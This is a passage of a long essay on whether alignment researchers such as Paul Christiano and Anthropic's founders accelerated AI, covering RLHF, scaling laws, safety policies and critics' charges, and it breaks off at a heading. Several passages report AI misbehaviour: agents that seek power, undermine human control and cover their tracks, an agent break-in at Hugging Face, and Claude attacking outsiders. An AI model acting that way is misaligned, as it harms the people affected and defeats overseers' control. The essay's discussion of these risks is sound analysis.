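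He was more interested in methods that might cope with this. In his *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by having many copies of an AI work on parts of it, and the AI then learns from the combined answer. His colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed *debate*, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. Both methods need a model that can learn from a limited number of costly human judgments, so Christiano wanted to get that working first. He also thought few researchers would care about the deeper failures of a method that nobody had built.

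Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and an early version of amplification by the end of that year. He now says both forecasts were about two and a half times too optimistic. Irving's team finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which then applied RLHF to summarising text. The result looked good enough to use in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

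Yudkowsky seldom praises this kind of research, but he liked the summarisation paper. According to a comment on *What just happened?*, he was pleased that the researchers had realised the method would break if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much it broke. Christiano had hoped to learn this by building the simple version.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues called their models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the extra training improved answers more than making the model about 135 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT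 was also more truthful. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text it was given, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3.

Christiano was a co-author, though he had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. Ouyang and colleagues presented the work as alignment because it made models do what users intended. It was also product development, and most of the prompts came from people trying out the company's commercial service. A model that does what its user wants is easier to sell, so the same experiment could serve both purposes.

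OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Richard Ngo, who worked there at the time, writes in *What just happened?* that ChatGPT used techniques from InstructGPT and, as he understands it, much of the code of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some of his colleagues had worked on WebGPT as an alignment project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. By January 2023 ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster.

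DeepMind took a similar path. Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as later concluding, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

### Christiano, Ngo and Marks

Christiano published his retrospective in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He stood by the work, which he thought had fixed basic faults, given researchers practice at turning theory into working systems, and made it easier to study harder problems. He thought the critics overrated its commercial importance. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days" and made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten.

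Ngo reached a much harsher conclusion in August 2026. He argues that alignment researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly did the opposite. He calls this tendency to produce the reverse of one's stated goals *pessimization*. Christiano, Irving and Leike had all justified RLHF as a step towards better supervision, and Ngo thinks the next step more or less never happened. He knows of only two attempts at more principled work of that kind at OpenAI, and neither got very far.

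Ngo claims that people who pessimize cannot be trusted with great power. He does not say he is sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world. One commenter objected to the word "pessimize" because most readers would take it to mean that these researchers left alignment worse off than if they had done nothing. That is a much bigger claim than Ngo's evidence supports. It would require comparing today's AI with equally capable AI in a world without alignment researchers, and the commenter thought alignment was probably better off in the actual world.

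Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI whose work people find hard to check, replied that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He said that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change his own career. But he did not think Ngo had shown that they had made things worse, because Ngo had listed the downsides of alignment work and assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

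Marks named several possible benefits. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They reason in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can also help with work that no automatic test can grade, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks added that progress on alignment will nearly always make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the faults users notice are alignment faults. Ngo's evidence that RLHF helped sell chatbots therefore doesn't show that RLHF was a mistake.

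Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Marks names benefits of alignment work without measuring them, so his reply shows only that Ngo has not established that the work did more harm than good, not that it did more good than harm. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Marks works for one of the companies Ngo criticizes and Ngo, as a commenter told him, has gained status from attacking them.

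### Disagreements about facts

The easiest question to test is how much RLHF added beyond simpler training. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good conversations. Ngo finds this suspect, citing the result that the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter one.

He seems to have misread that result. He adds in brackets that the larger model had already received supervised training, but the comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had not. The relevant chart uses the supervised model only as a baseline for comparing the others. The result therefore shows that InstructGPT's training was much better than none, but it doesn't show that RLHF was much better than supervised training.

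Another figure from Ouyang and colleagues better supports Ngo's argument. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73 per cent of the time, so RLHF made a real difference, though a smaller one than Ngo's example suggests.

Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, suspected that the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was inflated because the researchers had trained it to please the same contractors who judged it. Ngo later conceded that this might make the effect much smaller. He may have conceded too much, because Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

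Evidence from products is weaker. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka pointed to Microsoft's early 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. He thought it showed that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But he relied on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and one product can fail for many reasons. Christiano cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, that showed a real but modest difference. Those models may have differed in other ways. RLHF clearly made chatbots better, but nobody knows whether a ChatGPT with only supervised training would have attracted 100 million users.

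Accounts also differ on whether Christiano supported scaling up GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured the "aggressive scaling" that set off the AI race. Ngo reports in a footnote that Christiano says he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano argued against it inside OpenAI while Irving backed it. Christiano's denial is not conclusive, since it concerns his own conduct and came years later, but anyone who blames him for that decision now needs better evidence than Mallaby's sentence. Christiano does acknowledge a part in OpenAI's early language-model training, which his estimate of "a few days" covers along with RLHF.

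### Disagreements about what would have happened otherwise

Christiano's main defence against the charge of acceleration is that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In a reply to Habryka, he said he thought a team under John Schulman had built ChatGPT. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good.

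Habryka was unconvinced. He noted that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. The only other lab Habryka knew of with a comparable system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone. Ngo similarly argues that the people most likely to have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't were alignment researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it. These points weaken Christiano's defence but don't defeat it, because companies with no interest in safety would probably have found the method eventually.

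We can only guess how much sooner it came. Habryka first said that ChatGPT's effect was like adding $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, which Christiano thought was far too high. But Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion for 2023, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks.

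Habryka still thought this money did three to five times as much harm per dollar as most AI investment, because more of it went directly towards building general intelligence. Applying his multiplier to Christiano's figure gives three to ten weeks. Once they had agreed on definitions, they were arguing about whether the world had lost a week or two or a couple of months because of ChatGPT, and neither could measure it.

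Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have had drawbacks, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. Researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an *overhang*. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used the same argument to defend speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, always assuming that some other shortage would slow things down later. He remembers Altman telling people that faster progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power.

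A commenter defended the idea by arguing that if powerful AI arrives earlier, the world will have fewer chips, so the last and most dangerous stage should take longer. This is coherent, but as the commenter acknowledged, it fails if early successes such as ChatGPT cause people to build chips faster. Marks agreed with most of Christiano's case for RLHF but thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Ngo has the better argument on this point.

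### Disagreements about integrity

Ngo's most serious complaint is that Christiano worked at OpenAI on projects that others there supported for quite different reasons, and that his reputation as a careful thinker made the whole company look more responsible. This complaint would stand even if RLHF had done no harm. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, but did find an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo admits that he and most of his colleagues did no better, and says he singles out Christiano for being the most influential.

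He also suspects that Christiano and others persuaded themselves of what they wanted to believe. As evidence, he notes that the first version of Christiano's retrospective did not mention ChatGPT, though it was written just after ChatGPT's launch, the most successful in AI's history. The omission is strange in an essay about whether RLHF had made AI more profitable. But Christiano probably wasn't trying to hide the problem, since he answered Habryka's questions about ChatGPT in public soon afterwards and later added his own estimate of how much he had accelerated AI.

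His career also fits poorly with Ngo's theory. A commenter pointed out that if money and prestige had motivated Christiano, he would probably not have left OpenAI to do theory at a small non-profit. Ngo replied that people get less out of a job like the one at OpenAI after a few years, so it is not very surprising when they leave.

Ngo said that learning Yudkowsky had liked the summarisation paper nudged him away from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably and towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. The second view seems the fairest verdict on RLHF itself. Christiano had explained in advance why he was building it and where he expected it to fail, and Yudkowsky, the harshest critic of such research, approved of the result. Christiano's public silence about OpenAI is harder to defend, since he did not need to foresee ChatGPT to know that people were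 taking his presence there as a good sign.

### Return to OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced Christiano's appointment to its board on 9 September 2026. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised him for helping to define the field of alignment. The announcement listed his work on RLHF among his qualifications. He remained an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but agreed to stay out of its model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

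In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and he asked people to judge all AI developers by behaviour that outsiders could verify.

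Christiano worried most that AI might soon take over AI research, and that companies were training AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. The six months after full automation of research could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the transformer. Training agents to maximise reward could lead them to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described these figures as a rough way to convey his beliefs rather than the output of a model.

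Ngo protested publicly, saying he was sad and disappointed. He said ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He took the appointment as a commitment not to talk honestly about what AI companies were doing. He also gave up his membership of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, because he thought Christiano's outlook had shaped its strategy more than anyone else's.

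The appointment also raised the question of whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the clause, under which departing staff promised not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Willison (2024) quotes a source that describes the restriction as lifelong. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly. He said he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government or in 2026.

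This matters because some people supported the appointment on the understanding that he would resign and speak out if OpenAI behaved badly. One of them accepted that his silence about the agreement was evidence against this, but found his long explanation reasonable. The agreement also makes his lack of criticism after 2021 hard to interpret. But Ngo's original complaint was about his silence while he worked at OpenAI, which the agreement cannot explain.

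One commenter defended the choice as a reasonable division of labour, in which some people give up speaking in public so that they can reason with powerful institutions from the inside, and others stay outside and say what they think. Another asked why everyone accepted that a person had to choose. Christiano was already speaking less freely, and had softened the tone of his statement because he was becoming a director. One reader mocked him for this, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

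The defence depends on whether insiders can change what the institution does. The committee can block a release, but a sceptic pointed out that most of the extinction risk comes earlier, from training models and running them inside the company. Christiano's own main fear, that AI will take over AI research, concerns that kind of internal use.

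## Dario Amodei and the founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei helped write the 2017 paper that introduced Christiano's method, and he ran OpenAI's safety team. He also led OpenAI's effort to make its language models much larger. In 2021 he left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues to found Anthropic. People have praised and blamed him at every stage since, often for opposite reasons.

| Date of act | Act | Audience | Judgement |
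|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Richard Ngo, in August 2026 | Helped create the race |
| 2021 | Founding Anthropic | Safety community, in the early years | Mostly welcome |
| 2022 | Not releasing Claude before ChatGPT | Ngo, in August 2026 | Laudable |
| 2025 | Warning of danger and backing regulation | David Sacks, in October 2025 | Scaremongering for commercial gain |
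| February 2026 | Dropping the promise to pause | Center for AI Safety, in November 2026 | A weakened safety policy |
| February 2026 | Refusing the Pentagon two uses of Claude | Ngo, in August 2026 | A rare show of integrity, "to some extent" |
| September 2026 | Calling for an industry slowdown | Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the same day | Agreement |
| 2026 | Racing to build self-improving AI | Signatories of the November statement | "Not a safe AI company" |

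Amodei trained as a physicist and turned to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. The illness had once killed half of those who had it, but within four years a new treatment made it 95 per cent curable. Big Technology (2025), whose profile drew on more than two dozen interviews, traces his interest in AI to his sense that biology was too complex for people to work out unaided. He joined the AI lab of the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014. His father's death gave him a personal reason to want powerful AI soon, though he also had reasons to fear it.

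### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

The first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and few people noticed it. Amodei wanted larger versions so that his team could apply RLHF to them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". *What just happened?* quotes the remark from her book *Empire of AI*.

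GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Hao reports that some colleagues wanted to enlarge the models gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it would have time to make the model safe before a careless competitor caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

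Amodei had unusually good grounds for expecting a larger model to work. In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan and several colleagues published the *scaling laws*, which relate a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) to its number of parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it. With plenty of data and training, a model with N parameters has a loss roughly proportional to N^−0.076. Making it ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16 per cent. The improvement is modest, but a company can predict it before paying for the larger model. Amodei, Kaplan and two of those colleagues later co-founded Anthropic. The company, in an account quoted in the forum post *Just pivot to AI the secret is out*, credits them with showing how to make AI smarter "in a predictable way".

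Some people in Silicon Valley admire Amodei as a visionary for this work, according to Big Technology. Ngo thinks the same work did a lot to create the problem Amodei now says he is solving, and that Amodei has moved from racing for OpenAI to racing for Anthropic.

Ngo has retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, citing additional evidence. He had made the claim while contrasting Amodei with researchers who kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. He still thinks the paper did much to alert academic researchers to the prospect of AGI, though he generally approves of scientists publishing their results. The retraction does not affect his complaint about GPT-3.

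How far Amodei accelerated AI depends on who else would have built a model like GPT-3. Hao thinks only OpenAI would have. She reports that after GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, proposed pooling its computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ngo thinks she gives too little weight to Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, which would have brought such models within other labs' reach. Her evidence suggests that without OpenAI such a model might have come years later, but his objection is a good reason to doubt that the delay would have been indefinite.

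The safety half of Amodei's plan depended on OpenAI holding GPT-3 back. But OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020, so the world got a much more capable model without the long private period of safety work that was supposed to justify building it.

### Founding Anthropic

Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) ("Anthropic is not a safe AI company") reports that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about releasing and selling models, among other things. Former employees told Nolan that the group also did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei played a part.

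Anthropic never promised to stay out of AI development. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the effective altruism movement's forum, quotes the launch announcement, which invited people to help "combine safety research with scaling ML models". The founders reasoned that researchers could learn to control powerful AI only by working on it, and that a careful company could show others how to behave. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose board must weigh a public mission against profit. They also set up an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to elect most of the board, and the trust kept that power after Anthropic went public.

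Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, and Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried supplied much of its early money. People who welcomed the company in those years approved of a plan to build large models safely, so they cannot fairly claim to be surprised that it built large models.

Ngo thinks the plan was confused from the start. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose text assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly", now that capable models were available to study. He objects that the researchers invented an assistant, the predecessor of Claude, so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

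He does give Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. By 2022 Anthropic had an assistant it could have released, and by waiting it gave up the fame and customers that ChatGPT won that November. The public benefit was probably small, since OpenAI started the boom anyway. But Anthropic could not have known how long its restraint would delay a boom, so the decision deserves more credit than its result suggests.

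Many people in the safety community also believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, meaning it would keep up with the best models but not surpass them. The LessWrong post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* calls this a "quasi-commitment" and says Anthropic lost it in June 2024. A critic who replied to Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, calls it a broken promise. Ngo complains instead that Amodei never discussed the intention publicly, which made it harder for employees and outsiders to respond when the company began to advance capabilities. People who heard the assurance in private may have a real grievance, but nobody else can check what Anthropic promised them.

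### The promise to pause

Anthropic did publish its next commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, the company would not train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the required safeguards. Exame points out that this could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors carried on.

The policy was the main tool for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company behaves well and others feel pressure to match it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted rules of their own. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* says these are weaker, and that Google DeepMind's framework lets the company treat a release as less risky if similar models with few safeguards are already available. The same post says the race to the top never produced comparable rules at xAI.

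In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the evaluation group METR questioned the methods of one report but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low.

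Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023. The old promise was valuable because it would hold even if competitors carried on. People who trusted Anthropic because of that promise had good reason to feel let down when Anthropic dropped it, whether or not any accident has happened since.

Anthropic was nevertheless holding back its most capable model at the time. Amodei says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Until then it offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. The delay shows that Anthropic would still give up money for safety without a rule forcing it to.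 But Anthropic only delayed selling a model, while its old policy could also have stopped it from training one.

### Too cautious for Washington

Outside the safety community, many people thought Amodei worried too much. In 2025 he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and opposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He also called for limits on chip exports to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked him. Big Technology reported that some in Silicon Valley saw him as a controlling "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down and shut out competitors.

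The label made him angry. "I understand the benefit of this technology," he told Big Technology, after recalling that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti, who has years of experience judging what companies say about themselves, thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. If so, they were not faking their fears, though a sincere company can still profit from rules it believes in.

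The dispute with the government escalated in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted full access to Anthropic's models, and Amodei refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to comply. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

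Amodei's objection was fairly narrow. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first AI company to put its models on the government's internal networks. He thought that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy detailed records and AI could assemble them into a picture of any citizen's life. He wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer, with the restrictions on these two uses in place.

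The Pentagon applied the supply-chain label anyway. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation, and in September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The National reported in November that the litigation was continuing.

The refusal earned praise from some people who were otherwise critical of Anthropic. Ngo thinks the best evidence of integrity is standing up to powerful people when few others do, and he includes Anthropic's stand, with some reservation, in a very short list of examples. Mowshowitz praises the company for taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice. Amodei says the dispute could have seriously damaged the company's future. He was facing explicit threats when he refused, so the praise does not depend on how the courts finally rule. Someone can admire the refusal and still object to the policy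 change that same month, because the two decisions concerned different dangers.

### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

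He gave two main reasons. The first was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that if researchers spent even one or two extra years on alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger.

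His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that it promised them desks, badges and company laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on their pace. The US government might have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
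3. Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere do not speed up while American companies slow down. This could include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also give evaluators this kind of access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." In 2025 some people in Silicon Valley had seen Amodei as a doomer who wanted to slow AI down, and now his two best-known competitors were endorsing the idea.

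Amodei said his view had changed because capabilities were advancing faster than before. In posts reproduced in *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026), he wrote that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast was reckless. Anthropic had tried to find a middle path, and he now thought it required more caution.

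The essay by itself required little of Anthropic, because two of its three steps depended on other people. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes a November interview in which Amodei told CNBC what he meant by slowing down. He said AI had given companies that used to drive at 60 miles an hour the ability to drive at 200, and that Anthropic might choose 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on safety. Ninety is well below 200, but it is still 50% faster than 60. METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That is compatible with Amodei's kind of pacing, but most people wouldn't call it a slowdown.

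### The argument over the draft bill

Anthropic soon lost the credit the essay had earned it among people who follow AI policy. Within weeks, someone leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden much of the states' AI safety law. In return, it would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request.

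Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state law only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft to give states a larger role. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard, and that circulating a bill shows what a company would accept. The draft was also hard to reconcile with Amodei's June essay, in which he argued forcefully that government should be able to block releases.

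Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies to promote AI safety, then listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image. Amodei answered him at length in public, which Mowshowitz called "amazingly great".

- Four of Calvin's points concerned growth. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and was spending heavily on speeding up AI research, where Claude now led 26 per cent of development tasks. Amodei called this ordinary business that predated the call for a slowdown.
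- Two concerned rules. Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, and had added a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on how it used models internally. Amodei defended both as giving the company the flexibility it needed.
- The last three were the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's attacks on outsiders to a misconfigured test and not to misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Amodei agreed that it could have handled all three better.

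Amodei also gave his own list, which included actions that had lost Anthropic business. The company had backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. Its filters against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them and competitors used them as a selling point for their own products. It refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even those operating from other countries.

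Mowshowitz accepted that these things had involved sacrifices, but thought that Anthropic had had little choice in several cases. Amodei's list is good evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, and Calvin's that it is accelerating AI. Amodei hardly denies the acceleration, since he argues that the race to the top works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier.

### The flotation and the MisAnthropic statement

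Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest public share offering on record. The company ended the day worth almost 29 times its mid-2025 value of $61 billion, and Dario and Daniela Amodei each had a fortune of nearly $23 billion. The founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, though they are not obliged to. Nine days after trading began, Nolan reported that the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

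Anthropic's filing for investors included 93 pages on risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Mint reported that by September Claude was making more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement the day before trading began and called it the MisAnthropic Statement. The text says that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public, and of trying to amass power in the name of the greater good. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the centre's three supporting charges:

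- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while selling it to investors as an advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

At least 80 prominent people signed at the start, and the centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Max Tegmark and MIRI's Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

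The signatories could agree on the text partly because it can be read in different ways. They accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety means that the company tried to weaken safety laws, but someone who thinks AI needs hardly any regulation could sign this because they think Anthropic has supported too much of it. Similarly, a signatory may agree with the accusation about power because they fear that Anthropic will lose control of a superintelligence, or that it will keep control and dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw danger in a company convinced that its own dominance was for the greater good.

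Some of the signatories therefore had not changed their minds. Verdon never wanted the caution the company is accused of abandoning, and Soares has long thought that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods. Exame also notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

The charge about investors has the clearest evidence, since the filing contains both the warning about extinction and the boast about the advantage. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic was warning people in public while going "pedal to the metal" in private. But the filing was public, which makes Anthropic look more inconsistent than secretive. The charge about the policy is also accurate. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge, because Amodei had said in October that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.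 Both sides could be right if they mean different bills or provisions.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and it has not answered the statement point by point. A spokesperson later told Nolan, in a general defence of the company, that it had sought to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". On the day of the flotation, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of models for as long as it took to be confident they were safe and would stay under human control. This promise leaves Anthropic to decide when it is confident, whereas the one it dropped in February, though it sounds weaker, tied a pause to particular levels of risk.

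More than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One sign carried a line from a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which a comedian playing Amodei says, "I urge you to urge me to stop." On the same day, Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an attack on the whole safety movement, called Anthropic "the most doomery company in the industry". It objected that Anthropic and the signatories both want to put a small group in charge of everyone else's future.

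### Whether the race to the top worked

The case against the founders begins with their work before Anthropic, when they helped to show that larger models would be better and built GPT-3. They then started another company that had to keep up with OpenAI. Ngo thinks Anthropic ignores many of the harmful effects of this strategy. He expects its current work on automating alignment research to speed up recursive self-improvement, because an AI that can do alignment research can do most other AI research too. He also thinks the company relies on AI to check AI so widely that it could not reliably tell whether its models were deceiving it.

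The case for them is that competitors were going to build powerful AI anyway, and that it helps to have a company at the frontier whose leaders take the danger seriously. Even Ngo admires some of the research, especially the early work by Chris Olah's team. Sam Marks says Anthropic's leaders have generally been reasonable when safety staff ask for things, though he adds that if they have tricked him about this, they would probably trick other people too. But he thinks accelerating Anthropic is very unlikely to be the best option for someone who wants to improve the world, and he recommends independent evaluators and government institutes as well as the labs' safety teams.

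The debate about Anthropic's founders has focused too much on their motives. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's employees tend to be too optimistic about the company, while people on LessWrong are too pessimistic about its leaders' intentions. The critic who replied to him thinks intentions matter less than how readily leaders will take dangerous steps to gain power. That seems right, because a sincere founder who believes only his company can be trusted may take more risks than a cynical one.

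Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence other companies is easier to test. There is some evidence that it does influence them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote scaling policies after Anthropic did, and within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. But Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, so its clearest success in changing other companies' behaviour came when it was not in the lead. This suggests that a lab needs to be close enough to the frontier for its competitors to take it seriously, but gives little support to the idea that it has to lead.

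The benefits also depend on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes the problem is difficult but can be solved with Anthropic's methods and careful work by people who care. He writes that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problem goes well beyond those methods.

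## People who left the labs and people who never joined

Dario Amodei left one lab and founded another. Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon gained influence by leaving their labs and warning the public. Few people know the names of researchers with the same fears who never took a lab job, or who thought of ways to make AI more capable and kept quiet about them.

### Hinton

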